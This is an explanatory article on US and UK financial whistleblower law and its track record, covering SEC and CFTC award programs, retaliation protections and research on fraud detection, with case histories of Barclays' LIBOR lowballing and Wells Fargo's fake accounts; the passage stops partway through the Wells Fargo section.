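# Financial whistleblower programs and their track record

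## What financial whistleblower law offers an employee

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, most often by their own employer, to a person or body that can act on it. In finance, the whistleblower is usually an insider who has seen false accounts or rigged prices. Regulators value whistleblowers because the evidence of financial misconduct is in ledgers, emails and trading systems that outsiders cannot see. Since 2010, the United States has offered financial whistleblowers money as well as legal protection. Many studies and data now bear on whether the offer works, but most of this evidence is hard to interpret.

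Four public bodies matter most here. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US markets in shares, bonds and funds, and listed companies' published accounts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, contracts such as futures and swaps whose value depends on the price of something else. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), better known for inspecting workplaces, has a whistleblower office that investigates complaints from employees who believe an employer punished them for reporting. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms behave and takes tips from their staff, but does not pay for them.

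### Payment, protection and limits on silence

The payment comes from an award program, in which a regulator gives an informant a share of the money it collects because of the tip. Federal law requires the SEC to pay between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in an enforcement case with monetary sanctions (penalties, repaid profits and interest) above $1 million. The tip must contain information that comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC did not already have. Awards come out of the Investor Protection Fund, which the SEC fills with money from sanctions that it does not return to victims.

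The percentage applies to money collected, not money ordered, so an employee can be granted an award and receive nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who explained complicated transactions to investigators and pointed them to key witnesses and documents. The SEC granted the informant an award but made no payment because it had not collected any money at that point.

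The older protection the law offers an employee is against retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, harassment or other punishment for reporting. Two federal laws against retaliation partly overlap. One of them, Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applies to listed companies and their contractors. Under the text that OSHA publishes as *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct she reports is fraud or breaks an SEC rule. She must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the punishment or of learning about it. If the Department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court. If she wins, she gets her job back, her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs.

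The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets an employee who faces retaliation sue directly in federal court, gives her years rather than months to do so, and doubles the back pay she can recover. But the U.S. Code defines a whistleblower for this purpose as someone who has given information to the SEC, so an employee who told only her boss has to rely on Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The third concern is that an employee who has signed a confidentiality clause, as many employment and severance agreements require, may well think it forbids her to talk to the government. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations). This includes enforcing,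 or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for information that belongs to a lawyer's work for a client. Once an employee has approached the SEC, its staff may also talk to her without the consent of the company's lawyers.

### One employee's choices

Suppose Dana, an accountant at a publicly traded American bank, notices that her division keeps recording loans as sound after the borrowers have stopped paying. This makes the bank's published profits too high. Her manager has told her not to worry about it.

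She can stay silent, but then none of the instruments helps her, and waiting can hurt her if she later decides to report. A colleague may reach the SEC first, and her information may then no longer count as original. The SEC also cuts awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. She cannot collect an award if a court convicts her of a crime for her own part in the fraud.

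An employee who thinks the entries might be a mistake would naturally start by reporting them to a manager, the compliance department or a company hotline. Section 806 protects her if the person she tells supervises her or has the authority to investigate misconduct. No regulator will pay her for an internal report alone, though the SEC may raise the award percentage for someone who used the company's own system and then went to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 bars the bank from responding by telling her to keep the matter from the SEC, but otherwise has little bearing on a conversation inside the bank.

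She gets the most from reporting externally, to a regulator or other outside authority. If she goes to the SEC, she has a chance of an award, and both retaliation laws and Rule 21F-17 protect her. She does not have to tell the bank first, and if she has a lawyer, she can withhold her name from the SEC until it is ready to pay her. The U.S. Code forbids SEC staff to disclose information likely to identify her, but the SEC may share her material with prosecutors and other regulators, and may have to give it to the defendant in a public proceeding. Confidentiality also helps little if only four people at the bank could have seen the loan entries.

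Dana's choice of authority matters. If the false entries concerned swaps, the CFTC might be the right one, and it has its own award program. Section 806 would cover a report to a member of Congress, but Dana would get no award unless she also told the SEC.

Going to the press is much riskier. Section 806 protects reports to federal agencies, Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists. Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with SEC staff, so it gives Dana no defense if the bank sues her for breaking a confidentiality agreement by talking to a reporter. She might still qualify for an award, because information that has already appeared in the news can count as original if the whistleblower was the reporter's source and also submits it to the SEC.

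Or she can resign first and write to the SEC afterwards, since the award program is open to any individual. Retaliation law is less use to her then, because it covers what an employer does to an employee, and someone who leaves voluntarily will struggle to show that the bank punished her. Rule 21F-17 becomes especially useful when she leaves, because the bank may offer severance pay in return for a promise of silence. The bank can ask her to keep its trade secrets from competitors, but it cannot use the promise to stop her from going to the SEC.

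### How the laws came about

Congress passed these laws piecemeal, usually after a scandal. The False Claims Act became law in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army in the Civil War, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026). It lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it, in what is called a qui tam suit, and receive a share of the recovery. Congress increased the incentives in 1986. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, the share now typically runs from 15 to 30 percent, the Act triples the damages, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in FY2025. Dana could bring one only if the bank had cheated the government, for example by using its false accounts to obtain federal money.

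A qui tam plaintiff can pursue the case herself if the government does not, whereas an SEC informant can only hand over her evidence and wait. The plaintiff's power has faced constitutional challenges. A Florida court held the qui tam provisions invalid under the Constitution's appointments clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. The federal appeals court for the region vacated that ruling on September 1, 2026, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026). In Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*, attorneys at the law firm Sheppard expect the litigation to continue, because the appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided and a petition to the Supreme Court is likely.

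Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts from investors, collapsed in late 2001. The original Section 806, in the Labor Department's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), covered listed companies and those who work for them. The current version also covers subsidiaries whose figures go into a listed company's accounts, and credit rating agencies, whose high ratings for mortgage securities looked badly mistaken after 2008.

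Dodd-Frank became law on July 21, 2010, after the financial crisis and the exposure of Bernard Madoff, who had run a fraudulent investment business for decades. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, had sent the SEC detailed warnings about Madoff for years, but the agency failed to act on them. The Act provided for paying whistleblowers for tips and required the SEC to set up a separate office to run the program. The SEC (2011) adopted detailed rules the following year. The Act also created the CFTC's whistleblower program.

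### Why the track record is hard to read

The obvious test of these laws is whether they reduce fraud, but undetected fraud can't be counted. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended less on investors, auditors and the SEC than on employees, the media and industry regulators, and that access to information or monetary rewards made people more likely to speak up. Because the study covers only reported cases, it can't show whether insiders would be equally good at exposing the frauds that went unreported.

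The same economists later found a way to estimate the missing part. It starts from a simple identity:

share of firms whose fraud comes to light = share of firms committing fraud × chance that a fraud comes to light

Only the left-hand side can be observed. To estimate the last term, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited roughly a fifth of large listed US firms. From the end of November 2001, Andersen's former clients faced new auditors, a suspicious press and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before that date surfaced at former Andersen clients and at other firms.

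If both groups committed fraud equally often and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients, the normal chance of detection is the other firms' rate of exposed fraud divided by the Andersen clients' rate. With invented numbers, one exposed fraud per hundred ordinary firms and three per hundred Andersen clients would mean a chance of one third. The scrutiny presumably missed some frauds, which would make the true chance lower. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, and they infer that about 10 percent of large listed firms commit securities fraud in an average year.

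The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they were more dishonest, the method overstates how much fraud goes undetected, though earlier accounting research that the economists cite found no such difference. "Fraud" here also means alleged fraud, since the cases settled before any court ruled on intent. The estimated chance of detection ranges from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on which kind of misconduct is counted. Because the data come from before 2010, they describe the problem before the award programs began and can't show the programs' effect on it.

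The identity also explains why a count of exposed frauds cannot show whether a whistleblower law works. A good law should both raise the chance of exposure and deter managers from committing fraud. Suppose there are 90 frauds and a third are exposed, giving 30 cases. If a new law deters a third of the frauds and raises the chance of exposure to a half, 60 frauds remain and 30 are exposed. The count is unchanged, even though the law has prevented 30 frauds and exposed a larger share of the rest.

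Confidentiality makes these programs harder to study. On November 23, 2026, the CFTC announced awards of more than $11 million to 14 whistleblowers over what it called an extensive fraudulent scheme. It did not disclose their identities or further details of the fraud, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Awards Over $11 Million to 14 Whistleblowers* (2026). Informants need that secrecy, but it prevents anyone outside the agency from checking whether it would have found the fraud without them.

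Another problem is that agencies report on themselves. Congress requires the SEC to publish the number of awards, the types of case and the state of its fund every year, but not how many good tips its staff overlooked. The raw totals can also be misleading. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in FY2025. The Justice Department's record $6.8 billion total for the same year includes large judgments still under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug maker Janssen, as the Anti-Fraud Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, points out in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

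Yearly totals for SEC awards and enforcement actions also do not move together. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, puts awards at more than $158 million in FY2026, up from $60 million the year before. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that the number of enforcement actions fell by 22 percent over the same period, and SEC (2026) gives the count as 348. The two trends are compatible because an award comes after the case it rewards, but neither number measures that year's misconduct. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, commented in the agency's annual results that case counts and financial remedies are not the most telling measures of enforcement. He is right, although the point also suited the agency in a year when its case count fell.

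Researchers have several partial ways around these problems. Case histories, such as those of the LIBOR interest rate and Wells Fargo, show in detail what happens to an employee who speaks up and what a regulator does with the warning. They are a poor guide to how often these things happen, because scandals become famous when something has gone badly wrong. Economists can work out which incentives ought to matter, given assumptions about what people want and know. Laboratory experiments can test those predictions because the experimenter knows exactly who cheated and can switch a reward on or off. But the participants risk a few dollars rather than a career, so I would trust experiments more on the direction of an effect than on its size.

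Agency and court records reliably show what a regulator paid and what a judge decided. They omit employees who settled privately or never complained, so the success rate of retaliation claims is a poor measure of how common retaliation is. Statistical studies compare firms or periods with more and less exposure to whistleblowing. They come closest to testing deterrence directly, but they usually have to use detected misconduct, or accounting patterns that tend to accompany it, as a stand-in for fraud. Company hotline data include internal reports that never reach a regulator, but only from companies that keep and share such records, and a rise in reports can mean more misconduct or more trust in the hotline. Britain and the European Union can be compared with the United States because they do not pay whistleblowers, but their courts, fines and employment laws also differ, and there are too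 few jurisdictions to separate the effect of payment from those other differences.

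## Insider warnings about LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a daily estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Banks used it to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade body that ran LIBOR, put the swaps tied to it at about $350 trillion and the loans at $10 trillion. The CFTC (2012) cited those figures when it penalized Barclays, one of the banks that supplied the estimates, for submitting false ones over several years. Some of the employees who submitted the false estimates had objected at the time. Their warnings survive in emails and recorded telephone calls, which show who heard them and what the listeners did next.

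### How banks set the rate

Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. London time, in a given currency and for a given period, such as three months. The US dollar panel had 16 banks until 2011. The data firm Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor. The estimates were judgments, and a bank did not need to have borrowed anything at the rate it named. Anyone with a data subscription could see what each bank had submitted.

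Dropping the extremes only partly protects against a single dishonest bank. Suppose the 16 honest figures run from 5.01 to 5.16 percent in steps of 0.01, and the bank that should submit 5.10 submits 5.00 instead.

| | Lowest four, dropped | Middle eight, averaged | Highest four, dropped | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.01, 5.02, 5.03, 5.04 | 5.05, 5.06, 5.07, 5.08, 5.09, 5.10, 5.11, 5.12 | 5.13, 5.14, 5.15, 5.16 | 5.0850 |
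| One false figure | 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 | 5.04, 5.05, 5.06, 5.07, 5.08, 5.09, 5.11, 5.12 | 5.13, 5.14, 5.15, 5.16 | 5.0775 |

The false figure lowers the average even though it is excluded from it, because it pushes 5.10 out of the middle group and lets 5.04 in. Barclays' traders understood this, and in early 2006 two of them said they wanted the bank's figure "kicked out" of the calculation. A submission of 4.00 would have lowered the result no further than 5.00, so the method limits what one bank can achieve alone. It gives no protection if all the banks lower their figures together, because LIBOR falls by 0.10 if all 16 submissions do.

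In the example, LIBOR falls by three quarters of a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). One of the traders had about $80 billion of contracts resetting on a single day in March 2006. Over three months, one basis point on that sum is worth $2 million, so the single false figure in the table would have been worth about $1.5 million.

### False figures for profit and for reputation

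Barclays submitted false figures for two reasons, one of which was to make money on derivatives. The FSA counted at least 173 requests made between January 2005 and May 2009 to Barclays' dollar submitters, the employees who chose the bank's figures. Traders wanted the rate higher or lower depending on their positions that day. One submitter replied to a request, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting."

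The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with Barclays' subsequent submissions. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the requests, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. This comparison can't prove that the requests caused the changes, since rates also move for ordinary reasons. The submitters' friendly replies are better evidence. One submitter also admitted moving figures by a basis point or two to help the traders, though he thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he gave. Another denied taking any notice of the requests.

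Barclays also submitted low rates to make itself look healthy, a practice that regulators came to call lowballing. When lending between banks dried up in the second half of 2007, a high submission began to look like a sign of weakness. On September 3, 2007, a Bloomberg article pointed out that Barclays' figures were the highest on several panels and asked what was wrong with the bank. Senior executives worried about the publicity, and managers in Barclays' treasury department told the submitters to keep the bank's head below "the parapet". According to the CFTC (2012), this meant staying within ten basis points of the other banks.

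Barclays lowballed to reduce its own published figure, not to move the average. Even so, from September 2007 to the end of 2008, its three-month dollar figure was among the four highest on the panel, or tied with one of them, 89 percent of the time. On those days an honest figure would have been higher still and Thomson Reuters would have dropped it anyway, so Barclays' lowballing alone cannot have changed the three-month dollar rate then. LIBOR was damaged because many banks lowballed, as Barclays' submitters kept saying they did.

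### Objections inside Barclays

In late August 2007, Barclays' senior dollar submitter was already telling colleagues that other banks' rates were "unrealistically low". On November 29, the bank's submitters wanted to submit a one-month dollar rate of 5.50 percent. Their supervisor warned that this would be 20 basis points above the other banks' rates and cause an outcry, and Barclays settled on 5.30 percent during a conference call with treasury managers.

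A few days later the senior dollar submitter objected in writing. He told his supervisor that he had submitted 5.30 while Barclays was offering to pay 5.40 for the same money, and that he would have submitted about 5.45 if left alone. He wrote that Barclays and the rest of the panel were "being dishonest by definition", and asked to discuss it urgently.

The supervisor passed the complaint to compliance and to senior management, and on December 6 a compliance officer called the FSA. But the officer, who never spoke to the man who had complained, talked about other banks' low rates, described Barclays' own as within a reasonable range, and did not mention that managers were overruling the submitter. He then told senior management that the FSA thought the bank's approach sensible, and suggested continuing it.

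The bank's compliance department missed more than one chance to act. In September 2007, a manager asked it about the bank's legal obligations when setting LIBOR, and a senior manager pointed out the conflict of interest between submitters and derivatives traders. Compliance decided that no barrier between the two groups was necessary, and the traders' requests continued.

The last chance to act on an internal warning came in late October 2008, after the Bank of England had raised Barclays' high submissions with a senior Barclays executive. A member of Barclays' senior management then told the submitters to move their rates into line with the other banks. As the order passed down the hierarchy, the submitters came to believe, wrongly, that the Bank of England had given it. The senior dollar submitter replied that he would comply "reluctantly, gradually and artificially" and would not be posting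 honest prices. His sterling counterpart also objected and forwarded his objection to compliance. A compliance officer replied that Barclays should follow the BBA's rules and promised to raise the matter with senior management. He never did, and three days later a senior manager repeated the instruction in person.

### Warnings to the authorities

Barclays' managers also complained to the BBA, and were franker than the bank's compliance staff had been with the FSA. On November 29, 2007, a senior treasury manager told the BBA that the panel banks, including Barclays, were submitting rates that were too low, and suggested expelling offenders from the panel. In April 2008 a senior treasury manager described Barclays as "dirty-clean, rather than clean-clean", and the BBA's representative answered that no one was clean-clean. The managers did not disclose in either conversation that Barclays'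 management had given a standing instruction to submit low figures.

In June 2008 the BBA opened a consultation on LIBOR, in which it mostly asked the banks about their own conduct. The manager who responded for Barclays had been telling submitters to lower their figures, and he left this out of the response. In August the BBA announced that all the contributing banks were confident in their submissions and kept the existing process. Lehman Brothers failed the next month, and Barclays' managers again told submitters to keep the rates down.

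The best-known warning went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that monitors financial markets day to day. On April 11, 2008, one of its analysts, Fabiola Ravazzolo, called a Barclays employee to ask how reliable LIBOR was. The employee, whose name is blacked out in the New York Fed's *Unofficial Transcript*, said that borrowing dollars for three months actually cost eight to ten basis points more than LIBOR, and borrowing for one year about twenty more. He said Barclays had submitted the rates it believed were accurate until the *Financial Times* charted its figures against other banks' and its share price fell. Now, he said, "we know that we're not posting um, an honest LIBOR". Ravazzolo was sympathetic and told him, "You have to accept it."

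The transcript alone makes the New York Fed look more complacent than the bank's own account does. According to the New York Fed (2012), Ravazzolo told senior managers about the call immediately. The same day, a briefing note reporting that banks were understating their borrowing costs went to senior officials across the Federal Reserve and at the US Treasury. The New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, raised the subject with the heads of the main US financial regulators on May 1. On June 1 he emailed Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, a list of proposed reforms, including audits of the banks' submissions. The New York Fed published this account in the middle of the scandal, but it also released the emails and briefing notes.

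A Barclays employee had admitted that the bank was submitting false figures, but Geithner's email to King only proposed ways to make LIBOR more credible. King forwarded the proposals to the BBA, whose members included the banks on the LIBOR panel. The FSA, which could have punished Barclays, apparently never saw the email. Its internal auditors later searched for it and found no evidence that it had arrived.

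The FSA's internal auditors searched for every warning the agency had received between January 2007 and May 2009 (*Internal Audit report*, 2013). They loaded 17 million documents and emails into search software, read the roughly 97,000 that mentioned LIBOR or its euro equivalent, EURIBOR, and interviewed 20 current and former staff. They found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could be read that way. Thirty came from firms and 18 were market updates from the Bank of England. The auditors judged that 26 of the 74 mentioned lowballing directly, and most of those arrived between April and June 2008. The clearest were two calls from Barclays. In one, on April 17, 2008, a manager said the bank had put its head above the parapet, "got it shot off", and was now part of the pack.

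The FSA did nothing about lowballing in response to any of the 14 communications from 2007. Many were remarks of a sentence or two in long market bulletins, and none made clear who should act on them. Much of what they described could also have been innocent. With hardly any lending taking place, weaker banks would have had to pay well above LIBOR even if every submission had been honest. The auditors knew what they were looking for, an advantage the FSA's staff did not have in 2007.

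That defense is weaker for the spring of 2008, when Barclays was describing its own behavior. The auditors concluded that the FSA should have considered by then whether banks were lowballing. They blamed its preoccupation with keeping banks solvent and its habit of treating LIBOR, which it did not formally regulate, as the BBA's problem. The FSA had shown the same habit in December 2007, when the supervisor who took the compliance officer's call made no note of it and replied by emailing a passage from a 2002 FSA newsletter that gave banks colluding to manipulate LIBOR as an example of possible market abuse.

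Barclays also withheld information from the FSA about its borrowing costs. In March 2008 the FSA asked what the bank was paying to borrow for a year, and a submitter planned to answer LIBOR plus 20 basis points. His manager told him to bring the 20 closer to zero. The submitter remarked that it would be nice if the regulator knew, but Barclays told the FSA that it was paying exactly LIBOR.

### The settlement and the prosecutions

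On June 27, 2012, Barclays agreed to pay $200 million to the CFTC, $160 million to the US Justice Department and £59.5 million to the FSA, which had cut its fine from £85 million because the bank settled early. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, said the following year that authorities everywhere had discovered the traders' manipulation only while investigating lowballing.

Peter Johnson, Barclays' senior dollar submitter, wrote the protests of December 2007 and October 2008. The CFTC did not name him in its order, but his identity later became public. The FSA reported no dismissal or demotion of any submitter for objecting. Despite his protests about lowballing, the UK's Serious Fraud Office charged Johnson over the favors he had done at traders' request. He pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiracy to defraud, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. His conviction would also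 have ruled out a US whistleblower award.

The courts have since cast doubt on how prosecutors and judges treated the traders' requests. Tom Hayes, a former trader at the Swiss bank UBS, was sentenced to 14 years in 2015, later cut to 11, and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years over EURIBOR, according to Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overturns LIBOR manipulation convictions in Hayes and Palombo appeals*. In January 2022, a US appeals court reversed two other traders' convictions for manipulating LIBOR. The commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice in England then sent Hayes's and Palombo's cases back to the Court of Appeal, which upheld the convictions. The two men appealed to the UK Supreme Court (2025), which quashed both convictions on July 23. The Serious Fraud Office will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court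 quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

The trial judges misdirected the juries by telling them that a submission was automatically not "genuine or honest" if the submitter took any account of the bank's commercial interests, as 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains. The Supreme Court ruled that honesty depended on whether the submitter actually held the opinion he gave, a question for the jury. It also accepted that submitters typically chose from a range of possible rates, according to Jenner & Block's *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*.

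The ruling makes the traders' requests harder to treat as fraud in every case, though it does not make them proper. A submitter who thought both 4.90 and 4.91 were realistic could choose the one a trader preferred without stating anything he believed was false. Lowballing is harder to defend under the same test, because a submitter who writes that he will not be posting honest prices plainly does not believe his own figure.

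Cohen-Lask, writing in the *New Law Journal*, thinks the judgment could lead courts to overturn many similar convictions. Johnson pleaded guilty, so no judge misdirected a jury in his case, and he would need a different argument.

### Did insiders lack a reason to speak?

Lowballing lasted for years even though some people who knew about it had reason to report it. Barclays' submitters objected repeatedly, in writing and on recorded lines, without any prospect of a reward. Barclays also had its own motive for complaining about other banks, because their low figures made it look weak by comparison. This may be partly why officials did not treat its complaints as evidence of wrongdoing.

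People did give warnings, but the listeners largely failed to act. The Independent reported in July 2012 that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had ignored clear warnings. This is unfair to the New York Fed, which pressed for reform, though not for an investigation of Barclays. It also overstates how clear the warnings to the FSA were, at least before the spring of 2008. Much of the fault lay in how the warnings were passed on. The submitters' complaints were specific and included figures, but managers and compliance officers decided what to pass on, and they left out the most incriminating part. The officials who received the warnings were mostly monitoring whether banks could fund themselves, not looking for misconduct. An email chain sent directly to an enforcement department would have been much harder to mistake for market gossip, but neither the FSA nor the CFTC described any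 submitter sending one.

Lack of motive explains much of the silence about the traders' requests to submitters. At least 14 Barclays traders made such requests, and one used to shout across the desk to check that colleagues had no conflicting preference, so plenty of people must have known. Yet the FSA's auditors found no reference to this kind of manipulation in the 97,000 documents they read. The traders stood to profit, the submitters were doing favors for colleagues, and anyone who reported the practice would have been accusing people at nearby desks, and perhaps themselves.

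In its statement on the audit, the FSA admitted that closer supervision would probably not have caught the traders, since it could not put a supervisor in every dealing room. Turner suggested that better whistleblowing procedures might be more effective. By then the United States was offering money for such information, and in 2021 the CFTC granted an award of roughly $200 million that the press linked to a benchmark case.

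## Wells Fargo's fake accounts and the employees who reported them

By 2013, investigators at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, were logging thousands of allegations a year that employees had cheated to meet sales targets, often by opening accounts that customers had not requested. The bank had a hotline and an investigations unit, and it fired about a thousand people a year for such offenses. Yet the practice lasted from 2002 to 2016, as the bank later admitted. OSHA has found that the bank unlawfully dismissed three managers who reported suspected misconduct, though only one case clearly concerns the fake accounts.

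### How sales targets produced fake accounts

The bank's branch network, called the Community Bank, raised its sales goals almost every year. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by four independent directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling, traced the effects. Senior managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts against each other. Every January, the bank raised the daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed a gauntlet and had each manager run through it to a whiteboard and report the day's sales.

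The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who admitted cheating talked about pressure from managers and rarely mentioned bonuses. Many branch employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

The bank also based each year's target on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a region's customers want 1,000 new accounts a year, but its bankers open 1,100. If the target then rises by 5 percent, they need 1,155, and the number of unwanted accounts grows from 100 to 155. Another 5 percent rise brings that number to about 213, more than double the original 100, although the target has risen by only about 10 percent.

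Some bankers started by opening accounts for people they knew. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. Others forged customers' signatures or created PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had ordered, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss on the 2020 settlement. The bank tried to measure the quality of sales by checking whether customers put money into their new accounts, so bankers moved money there from the customers' existing accounts, which was called simulated funding. Some also entered false phone numbers so that the bank's survey callers could not reach the customers.

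In 2004, three years before she began running the Community Bank, Carrie Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank that rewards its staff for daily sales alone is "asking for trouble".

### Early warnings inside the bank

That August, a manager in the bank's investigations unit reported that cases of "gaming", or manipulating sales to earn pay or meet goals, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not reach their goals without cheating and feared being fired if they missed them. Two other banks had changed their sales incentives and then needed to fire far fewer people. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or scrapping the goals.

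The chief auditor, an employment lawyer and several Community Bank managers received the report. That December, a task force sent Tolstedt a memorandum about its work but left out the report's findings. Wells Fargo abolished the sales goals in October 2016.

Complaints kept coming in the meantime, many through the bank's EthicsLine hotline. Allegations of sales misconduct from all sources rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Part of the increase came from the bank's growth, especially its merger with Wachovia, but the rate per employee still nearly tripled. In July 2012 Michael Bacon, who headed the investigations unit, warned senior auditors and others of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". The auditors did not follow up, and one of them assumed that Bacon was doing so.

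### Why each complaint looked like an isolated case

The investigators generally did their job by looking into the employee named in the hotline complaint, and if they confirmed the misconduct, the bank usually fired that employee. Wells Fargo's directors found no sign that branch executives had pressed the investigators to drop cases. But firing the employee did not remove the sales target, which the next employee still had to meet.

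Wells Fargo's human resources department held a great deal of information on sales misconduct but had no way to combine it. Its lawyers handled lawsuits one at a time. Its auditors rated the controls "Effective" because the bank was catching and firing offenders. They judged the pay plans mainly by reading the plan documents, without asking bankers how the plans worked in practice.

Individual files would rarely have pointed to a more senior culprit. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 of them, a sample weighted toward managers, and found only nine in which an employee accused a district manager of explicitly ordering misconduct. Bankers more often described a boss who said late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. This is weak evidence in a single case, but it would have been hard to dismiss if someone had compared a thousand such cases.

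Executives who saw the totals found them reassuring. When Stumpf learned in November 2013 that the bank was firing about 1 percent of Community Bank staff a year for sales violations, he took it as proof that the other 99 percent were behaving well. The directors pointed out that the figure covered only people the bank had caught, and that firing 1 percent every year adds up to far more than 1 percent over time.

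Any large sales force will include some cheats, but individual dishonesty doesn't explain why allegations per employee rose so steeply, or why the share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012 as the goals became harder to meet. The share recovered after the bank began to ease the goals and monitor sales more closely. Claudia Russ Anderson, formerly the Community Bank's chief risk officer, still defends the number of dismissals. She told American Banker, in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that 5,300 dismissals over five years at 6,000 branches came to less than one per branch per year, which is correct, and that other banks were no different.

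### What the regulator missed

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal supervisor of national banks, also knew about the complaints. On January 13, 2010, its examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the incentive plans. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. She added that the bank capped branch bonuses at 10 to 20 percent of cash pay.

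Her first answer could have been true, because a trusted hotline does attract more calls. But the examiners needed to find out what caused the complaints, and the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that they had. Her second answer was irrelevant if employees were cheating to keep their jobs.

Later examinations had the same weakness. One in 2010 checked how the bank processed hotline complaints but did not raise concerns about why gaming was the largest category. The OCC planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level for 2011, then cut it to 20 days and looked only at how the bank's own auditors covered the subject. In November 2013 examiners admitted in an internal memo that they could not fully assess the Community Bank's safeguards against unfair treatment of customers, partly because they were short of staff.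 Two months later, without having tested any of the hotline allegations, the OCC told the bank in writing that it had found nothing in the pay plan to encourage aggressive selling.

Complaints made directly to the OCC did not fare much better. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its intake unit passed 14 whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices to the supervisors of large banks, who had no documentation on file for eight of them. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) concluded that an adequate process for reviewing whistleblower complaints might have uncovered the problem sooner. The OCC replied that it had already corrected the faults after its 2017 review, according to American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’*.

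### Exposure and penalties

The *Los Angeles Times* made the practices public in October and December 2013. The Community Bank paused its active search for violations into early 2014, partly because two senior executives, Patricia Callahan and Hope Hardison, worried that the bank was firing people without looking for the cause. Concern about publicity also played a part. Callahan wrote to a colleague that they were trying to limit dismissals, hoping the newspaper's story would not go national.

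After the Los Angeles City Attorney sued in May 2015, the board's risk committee asked management how many people the bank had fired for sales violations. Managers reported about 230 dismissals from one investigation, but the investigations unit had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. An earlier draft of the presentation had included the 1 percent figure, which was removed during a conference call that none of the participants interviewed could remember clearly. The directors concluded from the emails that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had most likely argued that the figure was unreliable.

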